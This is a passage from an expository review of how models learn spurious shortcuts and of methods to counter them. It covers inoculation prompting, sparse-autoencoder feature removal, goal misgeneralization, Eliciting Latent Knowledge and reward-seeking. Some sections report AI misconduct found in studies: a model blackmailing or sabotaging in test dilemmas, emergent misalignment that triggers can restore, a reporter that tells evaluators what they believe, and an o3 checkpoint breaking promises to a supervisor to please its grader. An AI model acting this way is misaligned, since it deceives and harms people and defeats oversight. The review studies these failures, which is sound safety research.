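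This was too optimistic for the bird photographs. With only the background covered, 5% false accepts cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi then adjusted the formula because the two kinds of bird are not equally common, which lowered the limit to 3%. In the cat and dog images, accuracy declined gradually instead of collapsing at a threshold.

### PEEL with exact and generated edits

Alavi turns these results into a method called PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn). It applies each kind of edit from a list and measures how much the edit changes the trained network's score, compared with harmless edits such as flipping the picture. It then checks a sample of the influential edits, discards any kind that too often changes the correct label, and retrains the network on the remaining edits.

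On the bird photographs, the list included an edit that pasted in a bird of the other class but kept the old label. This edit, new backgrounds and watermarks all changed the network's scores substantially, so those changes alone didn't show which feature was causal. The check identified the bird as the causal feature, because all 50 sampled bird swaps had the wrong label. Without the check, worst-group accuracy fell from 98.2% to 85.6%.

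A second version, MD-PEEL, finds candidate shortcuts by comparing pictures that the network gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with pictures it classifies correctly and confidently. A language model describes the differences and discards any that concern the object rather than its surroundings. This filter is sensible for a farmer, but it would discard the wrong features if the background determined the label. The method also needs the network to make suitable mistakes. On ordinary Waterbirds, 93% of the landbirds in the difficult set had a water background, and perfectly correlated data contain no landbirds on water.

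Alavi tested MD-PEEL with an *oracle library*, which contains the exact operations used to build the benchmark, and with edits from image-generating models. The table gives worst-group accuracy. UrbanCars images show cars with two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object. CelebA images show faces, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut. Spawrious images show dogs in various landscapes.

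| **Benchmark** | **Ordinary training** | **MD-PEEL, oracle library** | **MD-PEEL, generated edits** | **Best method given shortcut labels** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with watermarks | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | – | 42.8% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | – | 73.2% | 80.1% |
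| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | – | 46.5% | 44.1% |

With exact edits, MD-PEEL beat every method that used shortcut labels. But the library already contained the right edits, so the method only had to choose among them. Generated edits beat ordinary training in five of the six tests but performed much worse than exact edits.

The generated edits rarely damaged the object, because the final editor protected it. Their main fault was that they often changed nothing. Only 14% to 43% of the edits that the validator accepted as making the requested change had altered the background. An earlier editor redrew the whole picture, and on three benchmarks 39% to 81% of its edits that passed the validator had altered the object. On CelebA, two of the three runs produced no usable edits.

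### Imitating an experiment with existing data

In *Feature Matching Intervention*, Li and Xie (2025) propose a way to get the benefit of an experiment without running one. They train an ordinary classifier and group the training examples by its predictions. Within each group, they keep equal numbers of examples with each label, then train a second classifier on the remaining examples.

Suppose 1,000 images of the digits 0 and 1 are red or green, and colour matches the label in 900 of them. If the first classifier uses only colour, it predicts "0" for 500 images, of which 450 have the label 0 and 50 have the label 1. The method keeps those 50 and 50 of the 450. Doing the same for the images it predicts as "1" leaves 200 images in total, in which colour no longer predicts the label, as if someone had coloured them at random.

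The method uses conflict cases and an explicit assumption in place of the experiment. The conflict cases are the 100 images in which colour and label disagree. Under perfect correlation, the first classifier's predictions always match the labels, so there are no mismatches to balance them with and the matched set is empty. The assumption is that the first classifier learned the spurious feature. If it learned the causal feature instead, the method balances that feature and pushes the second classifier towards the spurious one.

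The method's results depend on this assumption. On a coloured-digit test where the link between colour and label reversed after training, the method scored 57.9% and ordinary training scored 10.0%. In a version where colour was a weaker signal during training, the method scored 27.0% and ordinary training scored 49.9%. Li and Xie attribute this poor result to a violation of their assumption. On Waterbirds, the method scored 64.8%, compared with 54.8% for ordinary training and 68.6% for the best of the other methods.

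Li and Xie also suggest testing the assumption by checking whether the first classifier's predictions relate to the labels in the same way in a second environment. For the coloured digits, they used 200 labelled images from an environment where the colours were mostly reversed. The farmer's equivalent would be 200 labelled photographs, mostly of cows on sand or camels on grass, which would be enough to choose the animal rule directly.

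## Telling the learner which feature matters

The farmer could also leave the photographs unchanged and state that the label refers to the animal. This adds no conflict cases, but it distinguishes the two worlds, because a surveyor with the same folder would state that the label refers to the ground. Some methods require a person to name the shortcut, which someone must first have noticed. Others require a person to name the intended feature, which anyone who knows what the classifier is for can do. In the least demanding methods, a person looks at the features a trained network uses and identifies the irrelevant ones.

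### Naming the shortcut

With a language model, the statement can be an ordinary sentence. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to short maths questions that were always in Spanish and always in capital letters. The model learned to do both, even on unrelated questions. To teach it only to use capitals, Tan and colleagues kept the same questions and answers but put the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" before each question. When they tested the model without that sentence, it almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the sentence was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and didn't capitalize.

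These two training runs used the same examples and differed in only one sentence, yet they produced opposite habits. That sentence must therefore have determined which habit each run produced, as the two-worlds argument implies.

Mentioning Spanish during training prevents the model from learning to use it. Tan and colleagues propose that this happens because training changes a model less when it already gives the answers a high probability. Suppose the model initially gives a probability of 0.1% to answering in Spanish and the same to answering in capitals. Each habit then contributes −log(0.001) = 6.9 to the loss. If a sentence mentioning Spanish raises the probability of Spanish to 95%, Spanish contributes only 0.05, so the model has little left to learn about it, while the capitals still contribute 6.9. When the sentence is removed after training, the model goes back to English but keeps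 the capitals.

The sentence works only if the model already associates it with the trait. Tan and colleagues first taught a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. They then fine-tuned the model on capitalized Spanish. "You are Bob" suppressed Spanish about as well as the explicit sentence did. "You are Alice" suppressed capitals too, but less effectively, and Tan and colleagues don't know why.

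They also applied the method to *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples greatly reduced the harmful answers, and the model still learned to write insecure code. A control prompt with similar wording that didn't mention any flaws had no such effect. The person writing the prompt therefore needs at least a rough idea of the unwanted trait.

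Inoculation also introduces a new shortcut. The added sentence appears in every training example, so the rules "answer in Spanish and in capitals whenever this sentence appears" and "always answer in capitals" fit the data equally well. A model that learns the first rule, even partly, can seem free of the unwanted trait until a similar sentence appears.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) measured this in models whose training data led them to identify as Hitler. After inoculation, none of them did so without a system prompt (instructions placed before a conversation). Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to 90%. Without a system prompt, the inoculated models gave misaligned answers 2% of the time, compared with 11% for models without inoculation, but some other prompts raised the inoculated models' rate to 13%.

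Even a prompt with the opposite meaning can bring the behaviour back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as the cue and found that negated versions of the prompt often still produced misaligned answers, although the effect varied widely between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt restores more of the behaviour when the internal activations it produces are closer to those of the inoculation prompt. Similarity between activations predicted the effect better than similarity between the prompts' texts.

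### An adapter in place of the sentence

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the sentence with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights attached to a model. Their method has three steps:

1. Train one adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Attach it with its weights frozen, and train a second adapter on the data in which both traits occur together.
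3. Remove the first adapter and keep the second.

In one of the nine tests, the training data contained harmful advice about extreme sports, written in French. The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. They trained the first adapter on 5,000 misaligned answers from unrelated conversations. While it is attached, the model already produces misaligned answers, so training does less to push the second adapter toward producing them.

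An adapter can also suppress a trait that no prompt can bring out. In another test, all the training answers were in French encoded with a letter-shifting cipher. The model couldn't use the cipher on request, so an inoculation prompt didn't make the encoded text more predictable and didn't stop the model from learning the cipher. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to write French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training data contained no unencoded French.

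Riché and colleagues also looked for prompts that unexpectedly restored the unwanted trait. In three tests where inoculation prompting left several such triggers, they found none with the basic adapter. The basic adapter also strongly suppressed the unwanted trait, but it weakened the wanted one more than inoculation prompting did. Versions that adjust the adapter's strength during training kept more of the wanted trait but left some triggers. Averaged over the nine tests, the adapters offered the best trade-offs, though the results are too uncertain to say by how much.

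Someone has to supply the adapter with examples of the unwanted trait on its own, not just a statement of which feature matters. In the French test, these are misaligned answers that aren't in French, which correspond to one of the empty cells in the two-by-two table. Unlike ordinary counterexamples, they train only the adapter, which the researchers later discard. Their content matters, because a random adapter of the same size worked no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

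### Naming the intended feature

People usually know what they want a classifier to do, even if they don't know which shortcuts their data contain. In Redwood's study of feature strength, naming the intended feature in the prompt usually helped with fine-tuning. A test with exact arithmetic was less encouraging.

In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) constructed 200 examples, each with two input numbers and one answer. The first input was always two less than the answer and the second always two more, so an example might have inputs 10 and 14 and answer 12. Both "add two to the first" and "subtract two from the second" fit every example. But for the inputs 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3.

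The first number was always in Chinese numerals and the second in English words, so the researchers described the relevant input by either its position or its language. They removed these descriptions for the test. The table shows how often the language model Llama 3.1 8B followed the intended rule.

| **Training method** | **First input intended** | **Second input intended** | **"Chinese" input intended** | **"English" input intended** |
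|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3% | 34.7% | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| Name the intended input | 54.2% | 51.6% | 56.3% | 36.8% |
| Describe both rules and say which to follow | 77.9% | 77.4% | 69.0% | 84.7% |
| Contrast the two statements | 96.3% | 100.0% | 96.8% | 97.4% |

On average, naming the intended input did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. A likely reason is that every example included the same sentence naming that input and both rules gave the right answer, so a model that ignored the sentence had the same loss as one that followed it.

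The method in the last row, *contrastive prior steering*, changes the loss itself. It uses each example three times, with no statement, with a statement of the right rule and with a statement of the wrong one. If L₀, L₊ and L₋ are the losses for the training answer in these three cases, it minimizes

L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋),

where λ and γ set the strength of the added terms. The minus sign rewards the model for making the training answer *less* likely after the wrong statement.

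This is a strange thing to reward, since the answer is still correct. Someone told to subtract two from the second number would also answer 12 for the inputs 10 and 14. But it forces the model to respond differently to the two statements, which ordinary training doesn't. When Gao and colleagues changed the minus sign to a plus, accuracy ranged from 60.0% to 96.3%, depending on the statement. They don't fully explain why the effect lasts after the statements are removed. They fixed the training procedure before testing and chose it without using any conflict cases, so the result doesn't come from labels used in tuning.

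The gain was smaller on a more realistic task with an imperfect shortcut. The model read synthetic patient histories, some of which included an early suggested diagnosis. In training, 70% of these suggestions were right. When the test suggestions were misleading, contrastive prior steering raised accuracy from 37.0% to 45.2%, still far below the 68.2% it reached on the same cases without a suggestion.

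### Explanations and reasons

A teacher can also attach an explanation to each example. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, tested this on rows of 20 numbers. The label depended on which of two numbers appeared more often, for instance whether the row had more 80s than 40s. A second pair of numbers served as the shortcut, and in one version of the training data, comparing their counts always gave the same answer as comparing the first pair's. The researchers added an explanation to the input, listing the two numbers that determined the label.

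With perfect correlation, accuracy stayed near 75% on test data in which the two pairs agreed only half the time. Hase and Bansal think the model most likely answered "yes" if either pair favoured it, which is the "cow or grass" rule again. This rule is right whenever the pairs agree and half the time when they disagree, which gives 75% accuracy.

Accuracy also stayed near 75% when the two pairs were uncorrelated but the explanation, a few numbers added to the end of a row of numbers, listed only the causal pair. The model exceeded 99% only when the pairs were uncorrelated and the explanation listed both, with another number in the input indicating which pair to use. Hase and Bansal warn against assuming that a model interprets an explanation as a person would.

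Models can also be trained to write the explanations themselves. In the studies that Hase and Bansal reviewed in 2021, this didn't improve accuracy. More recent work with much larger models has had better results. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could pursue its assigned goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered this only to 15%. When the training answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

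An example of good behaviour fits many rules, such as "avoid blackmail in stories like this one" and "don't harm people to reach a goal". Stating the reason for the behaviour favours some of these rules over others, which may be why it helped. However, the experiment didn't set two perfectly correlated features against each other, and the answers with reasons may also have been better in other ways.

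Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. Claude wrote the reasons, but people at Anthropic had chosen the principles those reasons should express.

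### Recognizing an irrelevant feature

Someone who can't name the shortcut in advance may still recognize it when they see it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), which relies on this ability. They tested it on a linear probe on Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained the probe to classify profession from short biographies of only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly.

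A single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. Marks and colleagues therefore use *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite an activation **x** as

**x** = *f*₁**v**₁ + *f*₂**v**₂ + … + **b** + error,

where the **v**'s are fixed directions, the *f*'s say how strongly each one is present, and **b** is a constant. Training penalizes large values of *f*, so that only a few directions are active at once. A person can often tell what a direction responds to by reading the passages that activate it most.

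SHIFT then has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data.
2. Have a person inspect the most important features and judge which are irrelevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still at zero.

The first step estimates how much the loss would change if a feature were set to zero. Testing every feature separately would be slow, so the method uses the slope of the loss. If a feature has the value 2 and the loss falls by 0.3 for each unit of increase, then setting it to zero should raise the loss by about 0.6. Marks and colleagues improve this estimate by averaging the slope at ten points between zero and the feature's actual value.

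This step picked out 67 features. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted feminine words in biographies of women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| **Classifier** | **Accuracy on profession** | **Agreement with gender** | **Worst-group accuracy** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
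| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The final classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, although its labelled training data included no male nurses or female professors. The autoencoders had already separated gender features from profession features, presumably because gender and profession are not perfectly correlated in the general text that language models learn from. The person then chose which features to remove. Someone who wanted to classify the biographies by gender could have used the same list and removed the profession features instead.

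Critics pointed out that this task was too easy to show that sparse autoencoders are useful. After they deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from the biographies, an ordinary probe trained on the remaining text reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group. They also found that most of SHIFT's improvement came from ten features in the model's first layer, which represents individual words before the model combines them with context. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for removing all 55.

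A reply to the critics accepts that deleting words works as well as SHIFT here, and that SHIFT may have succeeded only because it did roughly the same thing. But it points out that SHIFT can reveal a shortcut nobody has noticed, whereas deleting gendered words requires suspecting gender beforehand. I think this is the best reason to use SHIFT, but the biographies can't test it, because the researchers created the correlation with gender themselves and so already knew the shortcut. A fairer test would use a task where no list of words identifies the shortcut, and would give the list of features to someone who didn't know what the shortcut was.

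### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

SHIFT edits a classifier after training. *Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted concept while the model is learning. If a direction **u** of length 1 represents the concept, the method replaces each activation **x** with

**x** − (**x**·**u**)**u**.

For example, if **x** is (3, 4) and **u** is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). During fine-tuning, the model can't use the concept to fit the data, so it has to fit them some other way.

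In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) compare two versions of this method on insecure code, one using principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) and the other using features from a sparse autoencoder. They argue that the correlation is perfect here because a malicious persona accompanies every example of the coding task. The "task" is writing insecure code, and the unwanted result is misaligned answers to general questions. The last row shows their own method, GRASP.

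| **Method** | **Misaligned answers** | **Success at the task** |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Concept ablation reduced misalignment but also made the model worse at the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest this happened because a concept can be a shortcut in the new data and still help with the task, so removing it altogether also removes that help. In the nine tests by Riché and colleagues, concept ablation also had a worse average trade-off than inoculation prompting.

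### When a language model supplies the judgement

A language model could replace the person in these methods, just as one already screens proposed edits in MD-PEEL. It could read the passages that activate a feature and judge whether that feature is relevant to identifying nurses. But it would still need a description of the task, since labels of 0 and 1 could stand for either profession or gender. Given the word "profession", it can use what it learned from other text, such as that "she" is not part of what makes someone a nurse. The prior knowledge then comes from both the description and the model's pretraining.

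The judge doesn't have to be right about every feature. If it has an independent 5% chance of misjudging each one, the chance that it rejects all 55 irrelevant features is 6%, but on average it keeps fewer than three of them. A few leftover gender features may be too weak to outweigh the profession features, as in the maximum-margin calculation. Systematic errors are more serious. A judge that considers pronouns relevant to nursing would keep all the features that respond to them, and these may be the strongest.

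GRASP, the last method in the table, uses a pretrained model's prior without querying it. It first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the strongest direction in the changes to each layer's weights. It then discards the fine-tuned model and fine-tunes the original again, removing from every update the component along that layer's direction. The model can still use what it had already learned along these directions, but it can't easily learn more along them.

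The method assumes that the strongest direction belongs to the shortcut. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that this is likely if the shortcut is surprising to the pretrained model and the task is varied. A surprising persona pushes the weights the same way in every example, while a varied task spreads its effect over many directions. If the shortcut's average push is *k* times as strong as the task's and the task is spread evenly over *r* directions, the match between the strongest direction and the shortcut is at least

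1 − 2/(*k*√*r*),

apart from sampling error, where 1 is a perfect match. For *k* = 10 and *r* = 25 this is 0.96. For *k* = 1 and *r* = 4 it is zero, so it guarantees nothing.

GRASP also reduced a model's reliance on a shortcut learned from human-written text. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on posts about personal finance, 70% of which leaned right politically. On unrelated political questions, the probability of a right-leaning answer rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 0.397 with GRASP.

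GRASP doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut, but it targets features that are surprising to the pretrained model, which may not be the ones irrelevant to the label. A malicious persona is surprising in coding examples, but a model trained on ordinary photographs and text would probably not find grass under a cow surprising. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues accept that their guarantee fails when a correlation is natural, and think the method is right not to single out such a feature. Relying on a natural correlation can still cause errors, for example when a farmer's cows are on a beach. The intended feature could also be the surprising one, in which case GRASP would suppress what the developer wanted to teach. The researchers recommend inspecting the direction before removing it, which again requires someone to judge relevance.

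A model can also make the same mistake it is supposed to correct. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting training answers with a *preference model*, which is trained to score the quality of answers. This worked even less well than the selection that had lowered misaligned behaviour from 22% to 15%. They believe this was because the preference model was similar to Claude and no better at recognizing appropriate behaviour in those situations. Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes, which is doubtful when both were trained on much the same text. Developers can test a judge on other tasks where conflict cases are available, but the results are informative only if those tasks would reveal the same mistake.

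## Goals that earn the same reward in training

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent takes actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Here the candidate rules are goals. If two goals earn the same reward in every training situation, the agent may learn to pursue either one.

The best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the right end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin, which also ended the level. "Get the coin" and "reach the end" therefore earned the same reward in every training level.

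Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still avoiding the enemies and obstacles. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal.

The two-worlds proof applies here with rewards in place of labels. Suppose the agent is rewarded for getting the coin in World 1 and for reaching the end in World 2. On the training levels, any sequence of actions earns the same reward in both worlds, so training produces the same agent. The agent does experiment in a sense, by choosing actions and observing the rewards, but none of its actions can move the coin.

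Goals differ from labels in that a single route can serve two goals at once. The coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent heading there can collect it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on levels with the coin at the end got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. To account for such accidents, Langosco and colleagues calculate how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would run into it.

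When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more often, and a larger share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also learned to find coins elsewhere. But when Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region around one corner of a maze, the agent trained to find it kept relying on the corner until that region was quite large.

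In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line. When they then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted lines or yellow things, just as the meaning of the cow pictures depended on whether a farmer or a surveyor had made the folder.

### Searching for levels where the goals conflict

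A designer who can generate many levels may be able to find the informative ones automatically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) does this using *regret*, the best possible reward in a level minus the agent's expected reward.

Suppose a mouse in a maze earns 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the top left corner in 999 of 1,000 levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret (the reward it misses) of 0 in those levels and 1 in the other, so its average reward is only 0.001 below the maximum. Ordinary training usually maximizes average reward only approximately, so it may produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of *distinguishing levels*, in which pursuing the wrong goal can lose reward, is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training.

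Their alternative is to minimize regret on the worst possible mix of levels. An adversary, another part of the training program, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high. If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary selects levels with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the best by this standard is also within ε of the best average reward on any mix of the available levels.

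They tested this in three simple games. Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of the levels generated for training. In the game with the cheese in the corner, ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels to produce the right goal. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. The strongest version could make edited copies of useful levels and used a program that calculated the best possible score for each level. It was robust in all three games at every non-zero share they tested.

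A program that computes the best possible score in a level isn't usually available, so the regret-based methods estimate that score from the highest one the agent has ever achieved there. This can hide the levels that matter. If a mouse that goes to the corner has never found the cheese in a level, its highest score there is 0, so its estimated regret is 0 too. In a game about collecting keys and opening chests, where the agent was unlikely to get a high score by chance, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training, apparently because its estimates were poor.

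One of the two main assumptions Abdel Sadek and colleagues make is that the agent can train on distinguishing levels, although nobody needs to know in advance which levels those are or what the wrong goal is. If the level generator never produces any, the adversary has none to select. Editing levels can solve this only if the edits can create distinguishing ones, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

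They also assume that the reward is correct in the levels that distinguish the two goals. That reward favours the cheese over the corner. If the reward were for reaching the corner, the same search would find the same levels, and training on them would teach the mouse to ignore the cheese.

### Asking an expert

If no distinguishing levels are available before deployment, the agent can still ask for help when it meets one. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert, with a penalty for doing so. This is like a classifier abstaining when its rules disagree, except that the expert's actions also show what to do.

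The agent has to recognize when to ask for help. Trinh and colleagues found that asking consistently improved performance, but methods that relied on the agent's internal state tended to ask only after it had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that this internal state didn't represent the coin at all. An agent that has learned only to reach the end of a level has no reason to treat a coin in the middle as unusual. Its uncertainty can reflect a conflict between the coin and the end of the level only if it represents them as separate features.

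### Reporting the truth or the evaluator's beliefs

An expert can help only if they know the right answer, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers situations in which nobody does. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera there will show. The AI's internal calculations may include facts that don't appear on camera, such as a thief taking the diamond and putting a picture of it in front of the lens.

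The developers want to train a *reporter*, a program that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, reports what that state represents as true. Another, the *human simulator*, answers with its prediction of what a person watching the camera would believe. If the people who label the training examples are always right, both reporters fit every label.

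| **Situation** | **True answer** | **Label from someone watching the camera** |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| The thief takes it and fakes the picture | No | Yes |

The third row is the conflict case, and labelling it makes the problem worse. A photograph of a cow on sand labelled "cow" rules out classifying by the ground. But the label in the third row comes from the deceived person, so it matches the human simulator's answer and not the direct translator's. If 10 of 1,000 training examples are like this, the direct translator fails to match 10 labels, while the human simulator matches them all. Removing those 10 would make the two reporters fit equally well again, but the developers would need to know which ones to remove.

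More careful labelling helps up to a point. Investigators who inspect the vault would discover the fake picture, and their label would rule out a reporter that predicts what someone watching the camera believes. It wouldn't rule out a reporter that predicts what the investigators believe, and that reporter would be wrong whenever a thief fooled them.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu also look for an inductive bias that favours the direct translator. For example, training could penalize reporters that do a lot of computation, since predicting a person's beliefs seems to take more work than reading off an answer the AI already has. But if the AI's concepts are very different from ours, translating them could take even more work. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe similar possible failures for their other proposals. A network's default bias toward some features over others may not help either, since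 lying was among the weakest features in Redwood's ranking.

### Pleasing the grader or serving the user

In reinforcement learning for language models, a *grader* scores the model's outputs. If the grader rewards what users want, a model that cares about users and a model that cares about the grader behave the same way. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues distinguished the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) by changing what the model believes. They define *reward-seeking* as the tendency to act on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

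One method starts with a choice that has no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in computer code. Researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards single quotes and users prefer double quotes. In the other's, the grader rewards double quotes and users prefer single quotes. The documents never describe how an AI model behaves, so the copies have no behavior to imitate. If each copy uses the style that its grader supposedly rewards, the original model was probably reward-seeking.

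The documents have to describe the preferences of both the grader and the users. When Højmark and colleagues described only one party's preference in early tests, models inferred that other parties wanted the same thing, so a model that switched to single quotes might have been trying to please users. Højmark and colleagues also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve such a statement, or recognize a test and choose the answer it thought the testers wanted.

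To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the language model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it still worked for two of the versions, but the version trained to please users appeared to slightly favour the grader. The researchers think this version had not learned its goal well.

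They then applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later copies followed the grader more strongly when its supposed preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their behavior changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

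| **Stage of training** | **Grader rewards finishing the task** | **Grader rewards honesty** |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early stage and 68 at the late stage. The late-stage model's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later models simply absorbed the documents better, but concluded that this didn't explain the larger effect.

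The increase may not happen in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

The invented documents provide conflict cases for measuring a model's goal, but conflict cases for training are harder to create, because any behaviour that earns reward in training is behaviour the grader rewards. If developers start rewarding honesty, a reward-seeking model can learn that the grader now rewards honesty and keep the same goal. The human simulator poses the same difficulty, since it matches the evaluators' labels however they choose them.

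Varied training helped in CoinRun, but it could make reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

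Suppose a model trains on a million tasks divided equally among 100 environments. A habit that helps in only one environment can earn reward on 10,000 tasks, whereas working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on all one million. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can dominate if there is enough variety, even if it is very rare at the start.

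Serving the user and pleasing the grader both work across environments, so varied training environments favour both goals over narrow habits. But variety can't favour serving the user over pleasing the grader if the two always earn the same reward. In CoinRun, the useful levels were those that separated the coin from the end of the level, which new scenery or enemies would not have done.

### Training on pairs of equal value

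Developers often train language models on *preference pairs*, each made up of two responses to the same request and a label for the better one. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses these pairs to raise the model's score for the better response relative to the other. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified, linear version of DPO generally gives some weight to spurious features, such as length or agreement with the user, even with unlimited data.

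Their remedy, *tie training*, adds pairs of equally good responses and labels one of each pair as better at random. Let Δc be the difference between two responses in quality and Δs the difference in how impressive they look. The model's score difference is

*m* = *a*Δc + *b*Δs.

In a tie, Δc = 0, so *m* = *b*Δs. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss is

½[log(1 + e^(−*m*)) + log(1 + e^*m*)].

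The loss on a tie is 0.69 when the difference in reward, *m*, is 0, and 1.13 when *m* = 2. Training on ties that differ in impressiveness therefore pushes *b*, the weight on impressiveness, towards zero. It doesn't directly affect *a*, the weight on quality, because the two responses have the same quality.

Moya and colleagues also calculate the size of the effect in a simple case. If a share α of the pairs are ordinary ones, the spurious weights shrink to at most

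αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)σ²)

of their former size, where λ and σ² are the average squared spurious differences in ordinary pairs and in ties. With 30% ties and σ² five times as large as λ, this is about 0.32.

They tested tie training on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model that had to choose the better of two hotels. Which hotel was better depended on features such as price, distance and rating. Features such as building age and lobby size didn't matter, but had a correlation of 0.99 with quality in training. The table shows accuracy when this correlation stayed the same, disappeared or reversed.

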